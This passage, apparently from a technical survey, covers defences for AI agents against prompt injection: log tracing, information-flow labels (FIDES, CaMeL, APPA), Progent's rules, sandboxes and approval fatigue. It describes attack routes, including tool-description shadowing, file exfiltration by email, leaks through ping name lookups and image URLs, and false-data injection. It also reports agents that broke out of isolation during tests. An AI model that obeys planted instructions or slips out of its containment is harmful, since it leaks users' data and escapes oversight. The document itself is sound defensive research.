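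A log should also preserve the links between its entries. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined logs in which a banking agent cited its inputs by short codes, such as "in-3". The researchers removed the table that showed which record each code stood for, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 which records the agent had cited. In 28 cases the question couldn't be answered without the table, but the model gave a definite answer in 26 of them. Of these answers, 22 happened to be right, so a test that scored only correctness would have missed the guessing. With the table restored, the model gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple program that looked up the codes made no mistakes with or without the table, because it declined to answer when the evidence was missing.

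Tracing also requires a log that no one has tampered with. AgentTracer assumes that the attacker can't change the log, which may be false if the agent can run commands on the machine that stores it. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later edits detectable. Few developers seem to use such protections. Wang and colleagues found little mention of them in their survey of agent records, and *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard format for audit logs has become widespread.

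A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. Companies should therefore record an agent's tool calls outside the agent's own software.

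Written reasoning is the hardest requirement to meet. When Yao and colleagues linked calls by time instead of by the agent's written reasons, AgentTracer's coverage of the malicious calls fell from 90 to 59 per cent, and the share of injection points it located fell from 91 to 74 per cent. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 report from the UK's AI Security Institute, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

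The reasoning a model does write may also be false. AgentTracer checks that each decision in the reasoning corresponds to a successful call, but this confirms only that the call took place. An attacker could try to make the agent write a misleading reason, and the researchers didn't test adaptive attacks of this kind.

### Attacks that AgentTracer can't trace

The nodes in AgentTracer's graph come from the user's request and tool results, so the graph can't include tool descriptions. In the shadowing attack on Cursor, the description of a tool for adding numbers caused the agent to redirect the user's emails. AgentTracer couldn't have traced this action back to the description, even if the client had logged it.

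AgentTracer follows tool calls, so it can't trace an attack that works only through the agent's reply, such as a planted recommendation for an expensive product. If an agent runs a malicious script, the log may show a single call while the script changes files and contacts other computers. An investigator would need the operating system's records to follow those effects.

AgentTracer may be easier to extend to attacks that pass through memory. It could trace a harmful call to a stored note, find the earlier session when the agent wrote it, and continue tracing from there. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 attacks and located more than 85 per cent of the injection points, but they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

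In all these cases, someone must first notice that something is wrong. A deleted file or a strange payment will probably attract attention. But if an agent quietly copies a confidential file to an outside address and then finishes the user's task, the user may have no complaint and investigators may have no suspicious call to start from.

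## Blocking actions by the labels of the data behind them

Information-flow control allows or blocks an action based on the labels of the data involved, so it can stop a harmful action even if nobody notices the attack. If a rule forbids sending a confidential file to an outside address, the system blocks the email whether planted text caused it or the agent made a mistake. An attacker gains nothing by rewording the planted text. But the rule also blocks harmless actions whose data carry the same labels, and much of the research is about how to allow them.

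### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An integrity label records how trustworthy the source of a piece of data is. The simplest version has two values, trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may see the data. It can also have two values, public and secret, or list the people who may read it.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂. This is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted:

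trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

For lists of readers, the join keeps only the people on both lists. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who may not see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the readers

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

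so it may not reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply. Nobody in this example is an attacker, but the label still prevents a leak.

Before a tool call that could do harm, a policy engine compares the labels with the rules for that tool. The policy engine is an ordinary program outside the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives two basic rules:

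- The integrity rule allows a call only if everything behind it is trusted, including the choice of tool and the value of each argument.
- The confidentiality rule allows a call only if everyone who would receive the data may read it. If S is the set of permitted readers and R is the set of recipients, R must be a subset of S.

The confidentiality rule alone limits who can receive the data, but it doesn't stop planted text from causing a call. The integrity rule alone lets users share confidential data on purpose, because a call that follows from their own request is trusted.

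### The labels in the three-tool example

Suppose the assistant that reads web pages, opens private files and sends email has one label for its whole context. The user and a colleague may read the private file. During the attack, the labels change like this:

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for an emailed summary | trusted, public | trusted, public |
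| The agent reads the supplier's page | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The agent opens the private file | trusted, {user, colleague} | untrusted, {user, colleague} |

The agent then tries to email the file to an outside address. The integrity rule blocks the call because the context is untrusted, and the confidentiality rule blocks it because the recipient isn't a permitted reader. Neither rule depends on detecting the hidden instructions.

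The integrity rule can block legitimate actions even when there is no attack. For example, the agent may read a page that contains no attack and try to email the summary to the colleague. The confidentiality rule allows the email because the page is public, but the integrity rule blocks it because reading the page made the context untrusted.

Dropping the integrity rule for email would let the summary through, but planted text could then make the agent send public material to anyone, or send the private file to the colleague when the user hadn't asked for that. The policy suggested earlier for AgentArmor, which requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body, would work better. A single label for the whole context isn't enough to apply this policy, because it marks everything the agent writes after reading the page as untrusted, including the colleague's address.

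### FIDES: keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES, the system that scored poorly at tracing flows on TaintBench, was built for this problem. Its developers at Microsoft present it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The agent's main model, called the planner, chooses the tool calls but doesn't have to read every result:

1. Each tool result arrives with labels on its fields. An email's sender address might be trusted even though its body isn't.
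2. If a field's label is more restrictive than the context's, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The context keeps its label.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. FIDES fills in the content and its label just before the call.
4. If the task requires reading the content, the planner can send it to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable that carries the labels of everything the quarantined model read.
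5. The planner can also open a variable itself, but the context then takes on that variable's label.
6. Before each call, the policy engine checks the labels of the tool choice and the arguments.

In the example, the supplier's page is stored in one variable, and the quarantined model writes a summary of it into another. The planner then addresses an email to the colleague and uses the summary variable as the body. The address is trusted because it comes from the user's request, and the policy allows an untrusted body. The planted instructions reach only the quarantined model, which can't open files or send email. They could still spoil the summary, for example by making it empty.

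Some tasks require the planner to learn something from untrusted text. For example, if the user asks the agent to add a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, the planner has to know whether the email proposes one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, or to choosing from a fixed list, and can record this restriction in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on such an answer. The answer can still be false, in which case the agent might schedule a meeting that nobody proposed.

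FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy. If an agent takes the same steps in two runs whose starting data differ only in their secrets, the public effects of both runs must be the same, which means no step copied a secret to a public place.

The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer can infer from which actions the agent takes. If an agent sends a routine message only when a bank balance exceeds a certain amount, the message reveals something about the balance whatever its wording. Preventing this would roughly mean banning all public actions once the agent has read a secret, which the developers consider too restrictive. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) points out that a refusal can also reveal information that ordinary label tracking doesn't follow.

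FIDES also assumes that the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not cover tool poisoning. The false rule about email in the description of Invariant Labs' addition tool would have reached the planner as trusted text.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

The developers tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. Because the checks alone stopped these attacks, the main benefit of hiding text in variables was that the agent could still do some of its work.

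The count of zero successful attacks has two qualifications. The developers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels fitted the attacks perfectly. They also discounted three cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks on FIDES. Their reasons for discounting cases included that the policy allowed the action and that the attack changed only some text.

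This table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed without an attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES recovered some of the lost tasks everywhere except in travel. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks, so the checks hardly affected the ordinary agent there. GPT-4o also often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's score in travel rose from 41 to 68 per cent, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

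Current models probably handle variables even better, but some failures don't depend on the model. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule is supposed to prevent. The developers didn't use the yes-or-no answers in this test, so they may have missed a way to complete some of the other tasks.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan first

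Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, has a planner and a quarantined model too, but its planner writes the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL builds on a two-model design he proposed in 2023.

The planner sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the three-tool assistant, the program might look like this:

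```
page = read_page(supplier_address)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
send_email(to=colleague, body=summary)
```

A special interpreter runs the program, records where each variable came from and who may read it, and checks the policy before each tool call. Text on the supplier's page can't make the agent open the private file, because the program has no such step and the planner never receives the page.

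*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the quarantined model as unable to influence the program's control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order. However, if the program contains branches that depend on the quarantined model's answers, planted text may affect which branch runs, though it can't add a branch that the planner didn't write.

The number of branches depends on the kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Its plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 24.2 branches that depended on a model's answer. CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 1.9 such branches. The planner has to prepare for everything the screen might show, so planted text has many more choices to influence.

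According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL has no proof comparable to the one for FIDES. The paper points out that CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so skipping a branch can reveal a secret. The code that restarts failed runs is also outside the label tracking. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) notes that CaMeL also assumes the user prompt is trustworthy and doesn't cover side channels (indirect signals, such as how long a step takes).

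Willison quotes CaMeL's developers as writing that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". But when Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks, the policy checks blocked every attack but halved the share of tasks that the agent completed.

They also built their own agent, with a computer-checked proof that its labels follow the data. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The proof covers how labels spread, not whether the policy forbids everything it should, so the two failures don't contradict it.

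### When the plan is right but a value is false

A fixed plan doesn't protect the values that pass through it. In an example Willison discusses, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. If an attacker has put a false address in the notes, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still send the document to the attacker.

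CaMeL's labels are meant to fix this weakness in Willison's original design. The address came from the notes, so the policy treats it as untrusted. If the address doesn't match a known contact, CaMeL can ask the user or refuse to send the email.

The document's name also came from the notes, and a false name could make the agent send Bob the wrong file. The confidentiality rule blocks the email only if Bob is not allowed to read that file. A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true, so a correct name and a false one from the same notes have the same label. The policy could require a trusted name, but the agent would then need the user's approval even when the notes were correct.

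*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks in which the agent keeps to the user's task but acts on false data. Against leading defences for agents, false data succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.7 per cent for planted instructions. CaMeL let through 23.1 per cent of the false-data attacks with its normal label tracking, because the implementation lost some labels, and none with strict tracking.

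Parts of the same item also need separate labels if they come from different sources. An email's sender address comes from the mail service, while a stranger may have written the body. If the whole email has one label, the policy treats either the reliable address as untrusted or the stranger's text as trusted.

### Label creep and the layout of agents

Label creep is the build-up of restrictive labels as an agent reads more. It is why the ordinary agent with checks did so badly on AgentDojo. Sightline, RTBAS and GIF address label creep by estimating which inputs shaped an output. Another approach is to divide the work among several agents, so that a label on one agent's context needn't spread to the others.

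In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this approach without running a language model. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls, and in the main comparison distributed the calls among five agents. Some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label. Nothing could remove a label, so an agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task and passed it on with any data it sent.

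The researchers measured utility loss as

loss = calls that introduce a high label or run under one / all calls

If 12 of the 20 calls have a high label, the loss is 0.6. The loss is only a proxy for lost usefulness, because a real policy would allow some of those 12 calls, such as saving a confidential note to a private folder.

They compared several layouts. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other agent directly. In a star, all messages go through a central agent. The others were a ring, a hierarchy, random networks, and an ideal layout with only the direct links the task required.

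The mesh did as well as the ideal layout. When four calls introduced a high label, the loss was greater than in the ideal layout by about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring. In a star, the central agent picks up labels from the messages it forwards and spreads them to agents that didn't need the labelled data.

Across nine layouts, those with a larger share of the possible direct links tended to lose less utility. The rank correlation between this share, called connection density, and utility loss was −0.96. A rank correlation reflects only the order of the layouts, so it doesn't show how much adding links helps. The gaps of 3 to 5 points suggest that the benefit may be modest.

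More links also mean more to monitor. A mesh has 10 links with five agents and 190 with 20. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them each reduced the loss, but even the ideal layout had some, because some calls needed labelled data from earlier calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that developers also need safe ways to relax labels.

### Releasing data and trusting data

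A system should separate two kinds of controlled exception. *Declassification* releases confidential data to someone who otherwise couldn't receive it. *Endorsement* treats selected untrusted data as trusted. If a user lets an agent send a salary table to an accountant, that permission doesn't mean the figures are correct or that the agent should obey a note in the table.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that ties a person's approval to release data to the exact content, its sources and its recipient. Each approval works once, and if the agent edits the content, it needs a new one. Approval doesn't change the data's labels, so untrusted data stays untrusted after its release.

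Microsoft gives an example policy for an agent that posts in a team chat. The agent sends a message if the context is trusted or if everyone in the channel may read the content. Otherwise, it shows the user who would gain access and asks for approval. Planted text makes the context untrusted, so it can't make the agent share content with people who aren't allowed to read it unless the user approves.

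Endorsement is harder to control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* suggests that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt-injection classifier passes it, but warns that this could weaken the guarantees. Any attack the classifier missed would enter the agent's context as trusted text. The yes-or-no answers in FIDES are safer because they limit how much information an attacker can pass to the agent.

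### APPA's disposable branches

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, extend the idea of limited answers to larger pieces of work. In their system, also called APPA, an agent can read untrusted text in a temporary copy of its conversation:

1. The main agent starts a branch, which inherits the conversation and its label. The inherited label prevents the agent from using a branch to make confidential data look public.
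2. Before the branch reads anything new, the main agent fixes the form of the answer. For a bug report, this might be a ticket number, a severity from a list and a component from another list. Free text isn't allowed.
3. The branch reads the report, and its label becomes untrusted. The main agent's label doesn't change.
4. APPA checks that the answer has the right form, returns it to the main agent and discards the branch's conversation.

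The planted instructions never reach the main agent, but the branch can still return a false value that fits the form, such as "low" for a critical bug. Whoever deploys APPA must decide whether to treat the returned values as trusted. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo anything it did outside the conversation, such as sending an email.

APPA differs from a simple label check in two other ways. It checks the label that the context would have after a call, because a tool might read a confidential ledger and email it in one step, when the context's current label doesn't yet reflect the confidential data. When APPA refuses a call, it also gives the agent a way to make the call acceptable, such as getting a manager's approval.

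Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks, the 24-task AgentThreatBench and a set of 20 office scenarios they wrote themselves. The agents completed 64.2 to 91 per cent of their tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. No attack succeeded in 1,320 episodes with APPA, although in half of them the prompt encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions. With that prompt and no effective defence, 40.0 to 69.2 per cent of attacks on AgentThreatBench succeeded.

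If the 1,320 episodes were independent, the true success rate would be at most about 0.2 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. But the episodes repeated only 44 task designs. If each design counts as one test, the upper limit is about 7 per cent.

Much of the agent's usefulness depends on the exceptions. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 88 per cent of the office tasks, compared with 56.5 per cent without branches and 35.0 per cent without the advice after a refusal. No attack succeeded in either case.

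On the same office tasks, two versions of FIDES completed 36 to 46 per cent of the tasks and let through 26 to 35 per cent of attacks. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the APPA team wrote the FIDES policies and left out several rules that the tasks depended on, such as restrictions on the exact recipient. On AgentThreatBench with DeepSeek V4 Flash, both versions of FIDES completed more tasks than APPA but also let some attacks through.

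### FLOWSEAL's criticism of FIDES

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) is about people who talk an agent into revealing someone else's private data without using prompt injection, for example by presenting the request as ordinary shared work. The researchers argue that an agent's model shouldn't decide whether a privacy rule applies, because the person making the request can confuse it. They also criticize FIDES on these grounds, writing that its model performs all of the policy enforcement.

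The FIDES paper describes a policy engine, a deterministic program that checks the labels before each tool call and refuses any call that breaks the rules. The model chooses which call to propose and whether to read the contents of a variable, but it can't skip the check. If private records were correctly labeled with who may read them, the confidentiality rule would stop the agent from copying them into a document shared with an outsider, however harmless the request sounded.

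A narrower but fair criticism would be that explicit secrecy doesn't cover one of the team's attacks, which reveals information through the agent's choices rather than through anything the agent writes. The team didn't test FIDES, partly because they couldn't connect it to their benchmark.

FLOWSEAL labels each private record with its owner. A program intercepts every outgoing message or document edit. If the destination isn't already approved and the agent has read protected records, a separate model compares the proposed text with those records. If the model finds that the text reveals any of their contents, FLOWSEAL blocks the call, and the agent can ask the owner for consent.

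FLOWSEAL therefore relies on a model for a decision that FIDES makes with a fixed rule. Its proof of confidentiality holds only if the model never wrongly approves a text. But FLOWSEAL lets the agent send an unrelated message after reading a private record, which a strict label rule would block. In the team's tests, the agent using FLOWSEAL leaked 0 to 3.3 per cent of the private items and completed 72.4 per cent of its harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent under the best of the other defences tested.

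### Use in products

Microsoft has released FIDES only as an experimental feature. The company added it to Agent Framework, its library for building agents, in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft also reports that GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has experimental support for FIDES and that GitHub's MCP server can now add labels to its results.

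GitHub's server labels issues from public repositories as untrusted and files from private repositories as private. In the Pac-Man case, a policy could have used these labels to block the public pull request once the agent had read both kinds of data. Copilot doesn't yet support the labels for every tool on GitHub's server, or for any other MCP server.

Google says CaMeL partially inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that compares each action the browser's agent proposes with the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the action, which should make it harder for a web page to manipulate the critic. But the critic's decision is still a model's judgement, so it doesn't have the guarantees of a rule based on labels.

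All of these systems need someone to write the policies and keep the labels correct. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a system's security depends on both the labels and the code that enforces them. Microsoft's Agent Framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who adds a tool for reading web pages and forgets to label it gets no protection from the pages' contents. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer, but a single call to an unlabelled calculator could then make the rest of the run untrusted.

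## Limiting damage with sandboxes, permissions and approval

Missing or wrong labels do less harm when an agent has little access. Sandboxes, narrow permissions, separate sessions and requests for approval limit what an agent can do, and they work without identifying where an instruction came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Controls built on that assumption also limit the damage from a model's own mistakes.

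Each control leaves different gaps, which are easiest to compare using one example. Suppose the three-tool assistant from earlier is again summarising a supplier's page for a colleague, and the page contains a planted instruction to email a private file to an outside address.

### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox limits the files a program can open, the processes it can start and the network addresses it can contact. The operating system enforces these limits, so the wording of the planted text doesn't affect them.

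Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sandboxes the tool that runs shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. On Linux, bubblewrap restricts access to files, and a relay sends network traffic through a proxy, according to Anthropic's setup instructions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both kinds of limit. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

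In the example, a sandbox that blocks unknown network addresses would stop the assistant from uploading the file to the attacker's website. But the sandbox has to allow connections to the user's mail provider, or the assistant couldn't send any email. An email to the attacker goes to the same mail server as an email to the colleague, and the sandbox checks only where the connection goes, not the recipient's address inside the message. The assistant could therefore still send the file to the attacker with the email tool that the user deliberately gave it.

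*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one real attack that a list of approved addresses should have stopped and another that is harder to stop this way. In the first, planted text made the ChatGPT app for macOS load invisible images from an attacker's server, with the user's conversations in the image addresses. The app could contact any server, even when the user's request didn't require it. In the second, planted text got Claude Code to read secret keys and send them out with `ping`, a command for checking whether another computer is reachable. The keys went out in the name lookup that `ping` makes before contacting the other computer, which few people would think of as sending data. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its containment designs after other failures along permitted network paths.

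A sandbox also protects only if its boundary is where its owner thinks it is. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly simulated environments to the internet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions a different failure at OpenAI, where agents in internal evaluations got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

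### Rules on tools and arguments

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The simplest way to apply it is to remove unnecessary tools. The user in the example asked only for a summary of a web page, so the assistant did not need the file tool. But if the user wanted to send the colleague a private file, the assistant would need all three tools. To prevent the leak then, a rule would have to limit who can receive the email as well as which tools the assistant can use.

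Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a program that checks every tool call against rules of this kind. For the summary, the rules might look like this:

```
allow read_page   when address = supplier's page
allow send_email  when recipient = colleague's address
```

Their program, also called Progent, sits between the agent and its tools. Before each call, it does the following:

1. It finds the rules for the tool that the agent wants to use.
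2. It checks the rules that forbid calls first. If the arguments match one, it blocks the call.
3. It then checks the rules that allow calls. If the arguments match one, the call goes ahead unchanged.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. In the researchers' tests, it returned a message with the reason for the block and an instruction to continue the user's task another way.

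With the two rules above, Progent would block the attempt to open the private file, because no rule mentions the file tool. It would also block any email to the outside address. Progent makes these decisions without using a model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

The rules don't restrict the body of the email, so planted text could still make the summary misleading. Shi and colleagues put this kind of attack outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that trick an agent into preferring one of several permitted products. Progent also doesn't check the agent's reply to the user.

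Narrow permissions alone would probably not have prevented many of the attacks seen so far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies 11 real attacks on agents by the security principles they violated. Its table lists excess permissions in six of them (the text adds a seventh), but uncontrolled information flow in all 11.

### Who writes the rules

People can write fixed rules that apply to every task. For example, a company might forbid sending customer records outside the company, and a developer might restrict a tool that deletes files. Progent applies such rules in order of priority, so a lower-priority rule can't permit what a higher-priority one forbids.

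However, nobody can write detailed rules in advance for every possible request, so a language model drafts the rules for each task. It bases the first draft only on the user's request and the list of tools. Planted text on a web page can't influence this draft because the agent hasn't opened any pages yet. But Progent assumes that the tool list is trustworthy, so a poisoned tool description could affect the rules from the start.

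Some tasks need new permissions along the way. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to do the jobs in an email from Alice. The initial permissions only let the agent search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to Slack. The agent now needs permission to read other emails, look up a Slack account and post a message. One of those other emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

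Both the legitimate and the malicious requirements come from emails, and a model that drafts new rules from them could confuse the two. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to compare the new rules with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

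A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Shi and colleagues call a change to the rules a narrowing if the current rules already allow every call that the new ones would allow. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions. For example, limiting Slack messages to the user's own account is a narrowing, while adding the email tool is an expansion. The approver can be a person or a setting that always accepts or always refuses.

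As a further precaution, a model first decides whether the rules might need to change, and it receives the tool's result only if the answer is yes.

The solver guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but the first draft may already be too broad. If that draft lets the assistant email anyone, the assistant could send the private file to the attacker without breaking a rule. A later change could even restrict the recipient to a false address from the supplier's page, and the solver would accept the change because it narrows the permissions.

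### How well Progent worked in its developers' tests

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed nearly the same share of tasks. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In both tests, Progent automatically accepted every expansion to imitate a user who approves everything.

Most of the protection came from the first draft of the rules. When the researchers left it unchanged, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5 per cent. Accepting every change worked better than accepting none, probably because most changes removed permissions and only 6 per cent expanded them. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first draft and every expansion, though a reviewer in an experiment may pay more attention than a user with work to finish.

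The AgentDojo test wasn't fully automatic, because Shi and colleagues had written a rule that allowed harmless read-only tools in every task. They wrote no such rule for Agent Security Bench. Most of Progent's failures there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions were so similar to those of legitimate tools that the researchers doubt a person could tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Rules the researchers wrote by hand stopped all of these attacks.

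*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent, arguing that people make mistakes when they write rules and that planted text may cause an update to relax them. The solver ensures that such a relaxation is noticed, but it can't help if the approver accepts the change anyway, which the developers acknowledge users may do. All of these results come from the developers themselves. The next section covers an independent test.

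### Keeping tools apart

Another approach is to run tools in separate sessions, so that text from one tool doesn't automatically reach the others. Shi and colleagues describe IsolateGPT as a system that isolates applications from each other while they run and asks the user to confirm potentially dangerous operations, such as communication between two applications or an irreversible action.

In such a design, if the web reader, file tool and email tool were separate applications, the text planted in the supplier's page wouldn't have direct access to the file or email tools. To leak the file, the attack would need the web reader to communicate with the file tool, and the user could refuse to allow that. A request to involve private files should look odd to a user who asked only for a summary of a page.

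The summary still has to get from the web reader to the email tool. The user will probably approve that transfer, and the summary could contain planted text. If the task also required a private file, the user would expect both transfers, so the confirmation requests would do little to reveal an attack. Separating the tools works best when tasks rarely need them together.

One of Shi and colleagues' tests gives some indirect evidence about separation. It used a coordinator and six specialised agents for jobs such as banking, travel and web browsing. Even without Progent, attacks succeeded slightly less often against this system than against a single agent, but it also completed slightly fewer tasks. The researchers suggest that dividing the work limited the spread of attacks and made coordination harder. However, they weren't testing separation, and a different agent framework could account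 for differences this small.

### Asking a person

An approval request can stop an attack that the other controls allow, because a person may know that the recipient is wrong. In the email example, the user would have to see the full address and message. The hidden argument in Cursor's dialog, described earlier, shows why. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance now requires clients that install local servers with one click to display the whole startup command. It recommends, but does not require, that clients run these servers in a sandbox.

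Approval can't stop an action that the agent can take without asking. Claude Code asked before running many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but mistakenly let `ping` run without approval. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a program that makes approval part of a more general check. The model proposes an action, and the application running the agent decides whether to execute it, refuse it or ask the user. They don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

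The larger problem with approval requests is that people stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

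Anthropic also tested people on commands known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that the testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is much better evidence of fatigue. But even fresh testers missed more than four in five of the dangerous commands, presumably because many of them didn't recognise the danger, and sending fewer requests wouldn't solve that problem.

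Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than individual requests. However, users may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, not because it is dangerous. Reviewing a plan would also not reveal an attack that begins after approval.

### What developers do about approval fatigue

One response is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. This figure measures convenience, and doesn't show that people examine the remaining requests more carefully. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

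Another response is to have a model review the agent's actions in place of the user. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses a classifier to do this, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test (937 of 1,053), and its performance didn't decline over a session. Anthropic says that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Enterprise customers and those who use Claude through its API or a cloud platform still have to turn it on, according to Hyrax.

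The test is good evidence for replacing tired reviewers with a classifier, but not for relying on the classifier alone, since the classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, about one in nine. The test also covered commands in a coding agent, so it may not predict how well a classifier would recognise a wrong recipient in an email.

Google made a similar choice with Chrome's critic model. Microsoft's team-chat policy, also described earlier, still uses human approval, but only when a label rule would otherwise block the message.

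### What the July 2026 MCP revision changed

The main approval rule in the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires the application that runs the agent to get the user's explicit consent before any tool call, as the November 2025 version did.

The way servers keep track of a task did change. Under the November version, a client opened a session with a remote server and then sent a session identifier with each request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of these sessions first. Each request is now self-contained, and a server that needs to keep information between requests issues a handle, like the shop's basket identifier described earlier. The main purpose was to make large services easier to run, since any of a company's machines can now answer any request.

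Sessions were never a dependable way to keep tasks apart. Alexander (2026) explains in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session open until the user closed the program, so several conversations could share the same state. Handles let agents share some state and keep the rest separate. In Alexander's example, several agents researching products for one order share a basket, but each has its own browser. However, the model decides which handles to share, so they help organise work but don't provide a security boundary.

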